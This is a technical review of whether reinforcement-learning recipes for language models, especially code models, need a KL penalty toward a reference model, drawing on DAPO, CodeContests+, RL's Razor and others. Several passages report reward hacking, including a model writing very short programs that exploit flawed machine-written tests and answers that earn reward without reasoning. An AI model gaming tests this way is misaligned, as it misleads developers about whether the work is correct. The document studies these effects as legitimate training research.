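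Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO and DAPO apply reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, without instruction tuning first. A penalty would have kept the policy close to a model that is poor at answering requests, so these developers had little reason to want one. The penalty could be more useful for preserving code style, because a pretrained model's habits come more directly from human programmers than those of other reference models.

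### The argument from long reasoning

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the best-known argument for removing the penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started. But a model that learns to write long chains of thought may move far from its starting point anyway, so the researchers consider the restriction unnecessary and drop it.

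They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, on 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the score rose from near zero to 50%, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model built on the same pretrained model, and training took half as many steps. Plain GRPO reached only 30%. The researchers then added their changes one at a time:

| Change | AIME 2024 score |
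|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| Skip problems where all answers pass or all fail | 50% |

Removing the KL penalty is not among these steps. The experiment shows that a model can reach a high score without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

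Longer answers justify a smaller β, though not necessarily a β of zero. Suppose better reasoning shifts the policy by an average of 0.05 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer, this adds up to 25 nats. At DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the penalty is then 1, which a reward of 1 just offsets. DAPO allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, where the same shift adds up to 1,024 nats. For a reward of 1 to offset that, β has to fall to about 0.001, which happens to be DeepSeek-R1's setting.

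A higher pass rate doesn't always require a large divergence. Restricting the reference model to answers that pass gives a model that solves the problem every time, and its divergence from the reference model is ln(1/p), where p is the reference model's pass rate on that problem. If the reference model solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is 6.9 nats for the whole answer, regardless of length. At β = 0.04 the penalty would be 0.28, well below the reward of 1.

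However, the filtered model is defined separately for each problem, and it includes lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would produce about one correct answer. To solve new problems, a model has to change how it reasons in general, for example by checking its work more often, and this changes the probabilities of many tokens. DAPO's premise is therefore plausible for reasoning. It has little bearing on variable names or the structure of the final program, which can stay the same while the reasoning changes. Removing the penalty from the whole answer lets both the reasoning and the final program move away from the reference model.

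### Rewards with nothing to exploit

Another reason is that a reward computed by a fixed rule doesn't depend on a learned reward model. The KL penalty became standard partly because a policy can exploit such a model's errors. *DAPO* uses a rule that compares the final answer with the known one. A language model rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number, which makes the comparison very hard to get wrong.

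Tests for code are far less dependable. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined CodeContests, a popular collection of 13,610 programming-contest problems. Contest websites rarely publish their tests, so the collection's creators made many of their own by altering existing ones. Wang and colleagues checked 1.18 million of these tests and found that about a third broke the problem's rules for valid input. For example, a test might ask a program to order tasks that depend on one another in a circle.

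The researchers then ran 1.72 million real submissions, already known to be right or wrong, on 10,166 of the problems. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, either because the inputs were invalid or because the tests accepted only one answer when many problems have several. Tests that were too simple let incorrect programs pass.

If the tests accept wrong programs as well as correct ones, even a small penalty favors keeping wrong and correct programs in the reference model's proportions, which is a reason not to drop it. If the tests reject nearly all correct programs, a small penalty is too weak to matter, and repairing the tests or discarding the problem works better.

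Wang and colleagues improved the tests by having one language-model agent write programs that generate test inputs and another write programs that check whether the inputs are valid. The largest set of new tests nearly doubled the number of problems whose tests were accurate on both correct and incorrect submissions. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with DAPO's objective, which has no KL penalty, once with the old tests and once with the best of the new ones. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with the new tests solved 81.2% of medium problems in one attempt, compared with 78.6% for the old tests, and 34.0% of hard problems, compared with 32.9%.

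These gains show that better tests help a recipe without a penalty. The experiment had no run with a penalty, so it can't show whether one would have limited the damage from the old tests. *CodeForge-MA* provides more direct evidence of the risk, since its model exploited machine-written tests when the researchers removed the penalty.

### The cost of a second model

The reference model takes up memory and has to compute the probability of every token that the policy writes. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to answer science and mathematics questions from Indian entrance exams. The company dropped the reference model because it did not fit alongside the policy in the memory of two H100 graphics processors. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of this 21-billion-parameter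 model takes about 42 gigabytes.

Developers can often avoid the memory problem. Rastogi and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them, in their case only 0.15% of all parameters. Switching off the added matrices restores the starting model, so a developer who uses LoRA can get the reference model's probabilities from the same copy of the weights.

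The penalty still requires extra computation because the reference model must score every answer. Calculating a gradient takes roughly twice as much work as a forward pass, so this scoring adds about a third to the work of a single update. It adds a smaller share to the whole run, because the policy must also generate the answers token by token and a computer must test them.

Developers accept overhead of this size when they expect a benefit. DAPO skips problems whose sampled answers all receive the same result, which requires extra sampling. This added eight points of accuracy in DAPO's own experiment, but in Lian (2025), *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, it lengthened each training step by more than 25% without improving accuracy. Whether a reference model justifies its overhead depends on what it preserves, and the recipes that dropped it for efficiency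 did not measure its effect on code style.

### Does the penalty slow learning?

Many developers also think the penalty may slow the discovery of new ways to solve problems, because it keeps the policy near its starting point. This reason has the most experimental support, although the effect depends heavily on β.

Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, using GRPO with several values of β. Accuracy was best with β at 0.0075 and 0.01. Lower values brought no improvement, and 0.04 made the model much worse. Similarly, in the Archer experiments on programming problems, a β of 0.001 on predictable tokens beat both zero and 0.005. The best β was lower for Archer, whose model probably writes much longer answers. This fits the calculation about length, but the two recipes differ in many other ways too.

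The extent of the damage at β = 0.04 is a little surprising, because Lian used the k3 estimator, which pushes only weakly against tokens that training has made more likely. The damage may come from tokens that training has made very unlikely. If the reference model gives such a token 500 times the policy's probability, k3 with this β pushes the token's probability back up with a coefficient of about 20. Occasional pushes of this size could undo what the policy has learned.

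At a β of 0.001, the penalty is less likely to limit exploration, and DAPO attributes the problem to clipping instead. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. DAPO raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probabilities of rare tokens could increase faster, and the model's answers became more varied.

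### Faster at first, then worse

The KL penalty may also prevent a decline later in training. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images as well as text, on 20,000 questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures. It sampled eight answers per question and compared training with and without the penalty. The paper does not give the value of β.

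Without the penalty, the model learned faster and, at most points during training, scored higher on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images. Later its score began to fall, while the score of the model with the penalty kept rising slowly. The model with the penalty also did better throughout on general questions about images, and its scores fluctuated less. The researchers think that the model without the penalty was forgetting what it had known.

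The final scores that Hong and colleagues report are probably the best scores reached during training, because they give the same number for their own method elsewhere and describe it there as a peak. On MathVista, the original model scored 57.8%, GRPO with the penalty 60.5%, and GRPO without it 64.1%. Comparing peaks hides any later decline, so the higher score without the penalty doesn't rule one out. It also reflects how developers often work, since they can stop training when the score is highest.

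Their own method keeps the penalty but weakens it for correct answers to hard questions. If d is the share of answers to a question that are wrong, each correct answer gets the coefficient

$$\beta\left(1 - e^{\,e(d-1)}\right).$$

The β applied to a correct answer falls as more answers are wrong, from 91% of its usual value when one answer in eight is wrong to 29% when seven are. With this change, the model scored 66.1% on MathVista, higher than with the full penalty or none. The exact formula mattered, since a version that reduced β linearly scored only 63.5%.

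For code, this schedule would weaken the penalty where it may be needed most. When only one program in eight passes, that program may be correct, or it may pass by exploiting flaws in the tests. The method assumes that an answer marked correct is correct, which is a safer assumption for a mathematics question with a known answer than for a program checked by a few tests. The finding about forgetting seems more likely to apply to code. A model that loses general knowledge while training on one kind of question might also lose coding habits, but Hong and colleagues tested only image questions and did not look at style.

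### Collapse when rewards are rare

The most dramatic result in favor of a penalty comes from a toy task. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a two-layer network from scratch to reverse short strings built from two symbols, rewarding it only if the whole string was right. An untrained network gets a seven-symbol string right about once in 128 attempts, so about 94% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

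| String length | Errors with GRPO, penalty on | Errors with GRPO, penalty off |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | Over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | Over 95% |

Without the penalty, the error rate rose during training instead of falling. Kaddour concludes that GRPO's stability depends mainly on the KL term when rewards are rare.

This penalty, however, compared the policy with the copy of itself that had generated the current batch, not with a fixed reference model. The network started untrained, so there was no earlier model worth preserving. Kaddour updated the network four times on each batch, and the penalty limited how far the policy moved from one batch to the next, much as clipping does. It would not have stopped a slow drift over many batches. The result shows that GRPO can need a limit on each update, but it is not evidence for holding a model near its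 starting point.

DAPO skips problems with uniform results, where only a KL term can affect the update. In a further experiment, with groups of 32 instead of eight, Kaddour removed such groups from the loss, and the final error rate rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. He suggests that the groups had helped by pulling the policy back toward the previous batch's version after other groups had moved it. Removing them improved DAPO, but DAPO had no KL term, so they contributed nothing to its updates and only took up room in the batch.

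The same paper includes runs with language models of about 1.5 billion parameters, but these compare GRPO with the new algorithm, not GRPO with and without a penalty, so it is unclear whether the collapse would occur in a large pretrained model. Such a model usually solves some of its training problems from the start, and developers often remove the ones it never solves.

### Small groups and stale samples

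Lian found a milder instability in DAPO when sampling only two answers per problem. Without a KL penalty, the model did poorly, moved far from its earlier versions, and wrote noticeably shorter answers than it did with a penalty or with more answers per problem. Its gradients were also much larger.

Two answers per problem give only a very rough estimate of its difficulty. Their average reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and whenever one passes and the other fails, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a lone success on a very hard problem gets the same advantage as an ordinary success on an easy one. With eight answers, a lone success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the update reflects difficulty better. In Lian's GRPO runs, going from two answers to four clearly improved accuracy, and going from four to eight helped only slightly. A KL penalty can reduce the harm from noisy updates, but so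 can a larger group, and most published recipes already use eight or more answers.

Stale samples can also make training unstable, and *A Comedy of Estimators* found that a small penalty with the right estimator kept training stable in that case. Both problems concern whether training works at all, and a developer can often solve them without a reference model, for example by sampling more answers or more frequently updating the machines that generate them. A fixed reference also protects habits that the reward ignores, and that protection is harder to replace in these ways.

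### Rewards for what accuracy leaves out

Several of these projects noticed changes in how their models wrote and changed the reward to correct them. R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one. The reference model presumably mixed languages less, so a β of 0.001 was apparently too small to prevent the change.

Rastogi and colleagues had a similar problem with explanations. In early experiments that rewarded only accuracy, their model often gave a correct answer after its reasoning but didn't explain it well enough for a student. They therefore multiplied the accuracy reward by a score for format. A final answer of fewer than 100 characters scored zero, and one of 500 or more received full marks for length. The final answer also had to make up 30% to 70% of the whole output to get the highest score. They had no room for a reference model, so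 they do not say whether a penalty would have kept the explanations.

In Lian's GRPO runs, answers became shorter as β fell, and some earned the reward without any reasoning. Lian attributes this to the way GRPO divides by answer length, which favors short correct answers, and found that a larger reward for the required format countered the shortening. A stronger penalty also kept answers longer, but a β of 0.04 reduced accuracy too much.

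Explanations for students and comments in code both help readers without affecting whether the answer is right. These observations show that training can erode such qualities when the reward doesn't measure them. They also show that the usual fix, a minimum character count, is weak because a model can meet it with padding. A KL penalty toward a reference model sets no such single target, but it can only preserve explanations or comments that the reference model would have written itself.

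### Recipes for code and software agents

Not all developers of code models have dropped the KL penalty. The table includes one recipe for a model that judges other models' work.

| Recipe | Model in training | β | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter model for contest problems | 0 | None |
| Scaling Up RL | 1.5-billion-parameter model for code and other tasks | 0.0001 | Replaced with the current policy at each reset |
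| Archer | 1.5-billion-parameter model for contest problems | 0.001 on predictable tokens, 0 on the rest | Starting model |
| ExecuCritic | 8-billion-parameter model for functions, contest problems and software repairs | 0.01 | Instruction-tuned model |
| SWE-Critix | 30-billion-parameter model that judges coding agents | Not given in the paper | Fine-tuned model |

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, so their reference model had behavior worth preserving. They still used DAPO's objective unchanged, without a KL penalty. The two recipes from 2026, ExecuCritic and SWE-Critix, keep the penalty for reasons similar to those given before rule-based rewards.

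Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a coder and a critic together. The coder writes eight programs per problem and a computer runs the tests. The critic is a second set of LoRA matrices on the same frozen network. It reads each program, describes what might be wrong and estimates the probability that the program passes. The coder's advantage then becomes

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i,$$

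where A<sub>i</sub> is the usual advantage from the tests, S<sub>i</sub> is the critic's score relative to the group, α is 0.5, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. If the critic agrees with the tests, its opinion counts for more. If it doesn't, ρ falls toward zero and the critic has little influence.

With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score on six programming benchmarks from 44.9% with ordinary GRPO to 48.3%. On 300 real software issues, the share resolved rose from 14.6% to 18.3%. Cao and He set β to 0.01 to stop the coder from drifting into "degenerate styles that the critic happens to overrate". This is one of the few recipes for code in which style is a stated reason for the penalty.

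The penalty seems too weak to do this by itself. Two programs that both pass the tests have the same A<sub>i</sub>. The critic's correlation reached about 0.7 by the end of training. If ρ is 0.7 and the critic scores one program a standard deviation higher than the other, their advantages differ by 0.35. With β at 0.01, a steady difference of that size would multiply the ratio of the two programs' probabilities by about 10<sup>15</sup> at the optimum, almost entirely overriding the reference model's preference for ordinary code.

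The correlation term and the critic's training on test results rather than subjective judgments are probably the better protection. Cao and He report no exploitation of the critic. They ran many ablations, but none removed the KL penalty, so its contribution is unknown. They measured only test results and the critic's reliability, not code style.

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a model to judge whether a coding agent had fixed a software issue, rather than to write code itself. The model reads the full record of the agent's attempt and writes an analysis before giving its verdict. They first fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on 10,390 records with analyses written by GPT-5.5. They then used GRPO, with a reward for verdicts that matched the test results and a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. The original model gave the correct verdict 57% of the time, compared with 66%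 after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning also taught the model to follow the required format, which the original had failed to do in 9.6% of its responses. Here the penalty serves much the same purpose as it would for code style. The reward depends only on the final yes or no and doesn't measure whether the analysis is clear or even true. The KL term is the only part of the objective that favors analyses like those the model learned from. But Hu and Chong evaluated only the verdicts and leave the quality of the analyses to future work. They also did not train a version without the penalty, so their results cannot show whether it kept the analyses intact.

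Neither paper names the formula it uses to estimate the KL divergence, although the choice between k1, k2 and k3 changes how strongly a given β restrains the policy. Companies with closed models may publish much less. The DAPO researchers complained in 2025 that OpenAI's post about its o1 reasoning model concealed key technical details, and that the DeepSeek-R1 report seemed to have left some out too. Their first attempt to match DeepSeek's result with plain GRPO fell 17 points short. When a company does not disclose β, the estimator and the reference model, outsiders can't tell from the finished model's code whether a KL penalty helped shape its style.

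## What keeps a model near its starting point without a penalty

A model trained without a KL penalty (β = 0) can still write code in a style close to its old one. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own answers, which favors solutions near the starting model, and most recipes also restrain training in other ways, such as clipping and a low learning rate. Few of these limit the total change in how a model writes.

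### Learning from the model's own samples

Supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, raises the probability of answers that developers supply, however unlikely the model was to write them. If every example solves `second_largest` with a `lambda`, the model learns to write a `lambda` even if it never did before.

Reinforcement learning can reward only programs that the policy writes. *DAPO* samples 16 answers per problem. A style that the model uses in 10% of its programs appears at least once in 81% of these groups, while one it uses in 0.1% appears in only 1.6%. Training can still reach unfamiliar programs, but usually only through a series of programs that the policy already writes occasionally.

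### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this makes models forget less. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning across many settings. The reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The supervised answers for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1.

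They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly the same benchmark scores, while the supervised models' scores fell, most steeply after training on mathematics. HumanEval grades code by running tests, so it measures whether a model can still write working functions but not how readable they are.

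Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct samples. This model forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from outside the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the difference in forgetting came from the source of the samples.

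To find out what predicts forgetting, they turned to a much smaller problem. A network learned to classify pictures of digits and of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could earn full marks with the answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. As with passing programs, many different habits were equally correct. The researchers measured how much the network forgot about clothing and compared this with several measures of change:

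| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first (the order in the usual penalty) | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

R² is the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a curve fitted to the measure. The often-quoted 0.96 comes from this toy problem. For the language models it was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower value to noise in estimating accuracy and divergence. They measured the divergence only on the new task, so a developer can track it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

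Supervised training can also keep a model close to its starting point if the examples are right. Supervised training on digit labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that reinforcement learning without a penalty finds the nearest solution. They treat training with a pass-or-fail reward as alternating between selection and fitting. Selection keeps only the samples that pass, which gives the always-passing distribution closest to the current policy. Fitting then moves the policy to match that distribution as well as the network can. Repeating this leads to

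$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, P\* the set of policies that always pass and Π the set that the network can represent. If the network can represent any distribution, the result is the filtered model, which keeps the starting model's ratio between every two passing programs. On this account, dropping the penalty would do nothing to the style of working code.

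The proof requires Π to contain a perfect policy and to be an exponential family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have the geometry of such a family. The fitting step is a bigger problem for style. The proof assumes that the policy matches the passing samples almost exactly before it draws new ones, but real training takes a small step and samples again. The appendix allows inexact fits if their errors have a finite sum, but even one inexact fit can change the ratio of two passing programs' probabilities, and later exact fits would preserve the changed ratio.

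Through the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues described, small steps can remove most of a policy's readable programs while leaving it very nearly the closest solution in KL divergence. In the earlier example, readable programs fell from a third of the passing programs to about 7% by the time 99% of programs passed. Yet the final policy is only about 0.2 nats further from the starting model than a policy with the same pass rate that kept the readable share at a third.

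### Does long reasoning training contradict this?

*DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that long reasoning training moves the policy far from its starting point anyway, but it gives no measurement of the divergence. Its claim is compatible with *RL's Razor*, which compares solutions of equal quality, and the nearest of these can still be far away. The experiments also differ. *RL's Razor* trained a small instruction-tuned model for one pass through the data, whereas *DAPO* allowed very long answers and started from a pretrained model that solved almost no AIME problems.

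*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the DAPO model's next-token probabilities with those of the pretrained model at every position in the DAPO model's answers to AIME problems. The two were almost identical at more than 83% of positions. For SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe that started from the same pretrained model, the figure was above 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

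Even if only a small share of tokens change, the total divergence over a long answer can be large. If 17% of tokens diverge by 0.1 nats each, a 10,000-token answer diverges by 170 nats and a 200-token program by 3.4.

The changed tokens also had a large effect. Meng and colleagues let the pretrained model write answers but substituted the DAPO model's choice at about 8% of positions, some 280 tokens per answer. The pretrained model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 8% to over 44%, about the same as the DAPO model's score under the same length limit. Training mostly selected among tokens that the pretrained model could plausibly have produced. At positions where the two models clearly differed, more than 80% of the DAPO model's most likely tokens were already among the pretrained model's top three, and the pretrained model had given only about 5% of them a probability below 1%.

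This is only slightly reassuring about style, because style can depend on very few tokens. The readable version of `second_largest` uses the name `distinct` three times. If training changes the name to `s`, the function would look much less readable, but the two models may diverge only at the first use, since both would then predict `s` for the later ones.

Meng and colleagues studied answers to math and science questions, so their results don't show how much the tokens of a program change. Divergence was highest at the start of an answer and rose slightly again toward the end, which they link to formatting and the decision to stop. Operators and numerals were common among the unchanged tokens, but the same token could change a lot in one context and hardly at all in another.

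### How many weights change

Measurements of weights do include models trained on code. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared released models with the models they started from. The four reinforcement learning runs in this table all began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Model | Training | Data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | Mixed | 2.8% |
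| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | Mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder | Reinforcement | Code | 45.5% |
| Archer-Code | Reinforcement | Code | 52.5% |
| ProRL | Reinforcement | Mixed | 38.4% |

Training on code changed about as many weights as training on mathematics. ProRL, which ran for more than 3,000 steps, changed the most weights. The runs differ in both settings and data, so the table can't isolate the effect of either.

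Much of this apparent stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with two or three significant digits, so a small enough change disappears. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, every weight changed, but performance was the same. Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the stability, but they found that separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same regions of the weights, which rounding alone would not explain.

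Counts of changed weights also depend on the method. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one run left about 72% of weights effectively unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds most changes in the middle layers, counting a weight as changed if it moves by more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues note that a fixed threshold this large misses a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. Weight change also predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment, so a count of unchanged weights is weak evidence that a model's code still reads the same.

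### Clipping

Changes that stay within the clipping limit on every batch can still add up. With DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 on the probability ratio, a naming habit that starts at 1% probability could reach 85% in 18 batches. The KL divergence for that choice would not exceed 0.09 nats from the policy that sampled each batch, but it would reach 3.5 nats from the starting model.

Clipping only loosely limits how far one batch can move the model when answers are long. Zhu and colleagues prove that if clipping keeps every ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the divergence caused by one update is at most the number of tokens times −log(1 − ε). With ε at 0.2 and 10,000 tokens, that is about 2,200 nats. The bound is tighter for small updates, but it applies only to a single update. In their DAPO run without a penalty, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

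Clipping doesn't guarantee that token probability ratios stay within the limit. After a token's ratio passes it, updates for other tokens can still push that ratio further because they change the same network. *QUATRO* (2026) makes this criticism, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that clipping fails to bound the KL divergence.

Newer methods limit each update more directly. Lambert describes one, DPPO, which estimates how far the policy has moved from the one that generated the samples and ignores tokens where it has moved too far. He reports that recent recipes for agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, use such limits and have no penalty toward a reference model. In a terminal-agent recipe he worked on, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. Limits on drift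 from the sampling policy keep training stable, but like clipping, they still let the policy move to any style it can reach gradually.

### Low learning rates

The learning rate sets roughly how far each weight moves in one update. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics without a KL penalty, at a learning rate of 0.000003. After each update, about 99% of the weights were unchanged in bfloat16, although nearly all had received a nonzero gradient.

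The small updates still accumulated, because training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights. A weight of 0.01 must move by about 0.00004 before its rounded value changes, which takes about 13 updates of typical size in the same direction. If all 400 updates in these runs went in the same direction, the weight would move by 12%. Real updates often reverse direction, so most weights move less.

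A low learning rate therefore limits how fast the model changes but not how far it moves. Halving the rate and training for twice as many updates can lead to much the same place. Developers also can't choose the rate freely. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, training became unstable above about 0.000005. Shenfeld and colleagues used rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, so the highest usable rate evidently depends on the rest of the recipe.

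### Low-rank adapters

LoRA's small added matrices, called an adapter, limit the directions in which the weights can change. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the smallest possible adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in full training. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that adapters of this size can match full training in reinforcement learning. If so, a model trained with such a small adapter may well still learn to write `s` instead of `distinct`.

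Zhu and colleagues also tried freezing part of the network. When they froze about a quarter of the weights in the main layers, chosen to interfere as little as possible, the policy drifted about as far as in ordinary training, and average accuracy on mathematics was 56.2% instead of 57.4%. When they trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to each layer's main directions, the policy drifted more slowly, but accuracy reached only 53.8%.

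LoRA leaves the original weights intact, so a developer can scale the adapter down or remove it if the generated code becomes hard to read.

### Stopping early

Fewer updates usually mean less drift. Meng and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter DAPO run in which the difference from the starting model grew throughout training, fastest at the positions that had already changed most. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with β at zero in which the KL divergence instead rose and then fluctuated.

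The last few points of accuracy may do the most damage to style. This table applies Sinha and colleagues' equation to the earlier example of readable and convoluted programs:

| Programs that pass | Readable share of passing programs |
|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 33% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Stopping at a pass rate of 90% would leave the readable share more than twice as large as stopping at 99%. The example treats each kind of program as a single choice on one problem, and a real network would not follow it exactly. But it shows why a developer who stops only when the test score levels off may stop too late. To choose a better moment, the developer has to measure style during training, or at least record the KL divergence, which is possible without penalizing it.

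### Mixing in supervised examples

A developer can also continue to train on good examples during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, did this with its pretraining text. Lambert gives the added term as

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big],$$

where γ sets its strength. OpenAI's aim was to repair lower scores on standard language benchmarks. For a code model, the text could be well-written programs by people.

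If the examples answer the same problems used in reinforcement learning, this term acts like a penalty on the KL divergence with its arguments swapped and the examples in place of the reference model. At the optimum, the policy's passing programs then have the same relative proportions as the passing examples. If 90% of the passing examples are readable, so are 90% of the policy's passing programs, even if the starting model wrote mostly convoluted ones. Mixing in examples can therefore improve on the starting model's style, which a KL penalty toward that model cannot do.

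This result covers only problems that have examples. On other problems, the examples affect the model's answers through the shared parameters, and a model that still predicts human code well is not guaranteed to write human-like code when answering a contest problem.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that recipes without a divergence term have no safeguard against drift, and that the usual KL penalty makes matters worse by narrowing the policy. Their method, DPH-RL, uses samples from the starting model as rehearsal and doesn't need to run a reference model during training. In experiments on mathematics and on SQL, a language for database queries, it improved accuracy with one attempt and with several, and prevented forgetting on other tasks. The SQL result is the closest to programming, but it measures the correctness of queries, not their readability.

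### Distillation toward an earlier model

In on-policy distillation, the policy writes answers and trains to match the probabilities that a second model, the teacher, gives to each token. Lambert describes it as minimizing

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T),$$

where π<sub>T</sub> is the teacher. If the teacher is the model from before reinforcement learning, this is the ordinary KL penalty without the reward. Combining the two on the same problems would simply bring the penalty back.

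When distillation is a separate stage, however, a developer can choose which requests the anchor applies to. The developer could train on contest problems with β at zero, then have the policy answer everyday programming requests and distill toward the earlier model on those answers alone. This would limit drift on everyday requests and leave contest solutions unconstrained. It might also undo some of what the model had learned from the contest problems, since both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. Lambert's lecture presents distillation as a way to learn from a teacher and does not test it as an anchor.

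Distillation is also weak at restoring a habit that has nearly disappeared, because it trains on the policy's current outputs. If the policy's use of `distinct` has fallen from 80% to 1%, as in the earlier example, a sample of eight of its programs will probably not contain the name, whereas about six of eight rehearsal samples from the earlier model will. Averaged over many samples, rehearsal pushes the policy back toward `distinct` about 13 times as strongly as distillation does.

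## What experiments on code show

No published study seems to have tested the KL penalty directly by training one code model on test results with several values of β and comparing how readable its passing programs are. In Kadam's review of 628 studies, which covers research up to October 2026, little work comes close to this. Of the 124 studies on training techniques meant to improve a model's code, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam also found no study that measured longer answers or test gaming, two known side effects of reinforcement learning, as effects on code quality.

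The evidence on how the penalty affects style is indirect, because some experiments vary the penalty coefficient β without measuring style, and others measure something close to style but keep β fixed.

### Code experiments that varied β

Archer, *CodeForge-MA*, and Shah and colleagues each trained models on code problems with different values of β. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) adds a comparison in which the model is rewarded for confidence in its own answers instead of for passing tests. The paper covers four measures of confidence.

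| Experiment | Reward | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archer | Solving contest problems | 0, 0.001 and 0.005 on predictable tokens | Most accurate at 0.001 |
| *CodeForge-MA* | Fraction of tests passed | 0 and 0.02 | Without the penalty, very short programs that exploited odd test cases |
| Shah and colleagues | Predicting a program's input or output | 0 and 0.1 | More accurate without the penalty |
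| *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* | The model's own confidence | 0 and 0.005 | Penalty moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model |

None of these results concerns the readability of working programs. *CodeForge-MA* comes closest because it deals with very short programs that exploit a flaw in the tests, which are bad code by any standard. But a model that has stopped exploiting tests may still write solutions that are hard to read.

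A reward based on the model's confidence can rise while its answers get worse, because the model can become more confident without becoming better at programming. Tests mostly avoid this problem, since a program that fails them earns nothing, however confident the model was. The moderate benefit of the penalty in the runs with confidence rewards is therefore weak evidence of what it would do when the reward comes from tests.

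### PPOCoder and similarity to human code

An older system, PPOCoder, did measure closeness to human code. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) used it to train code models with PPO and a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. They wanted the penalty to control exploration and keep the model from forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Earlier systems tried to prevent forgetting by continuing to train on supplied solutions, token by token. Shojaee and colleagues argue that too much of this training makes a model memorize solutions and do worse on new tasks.

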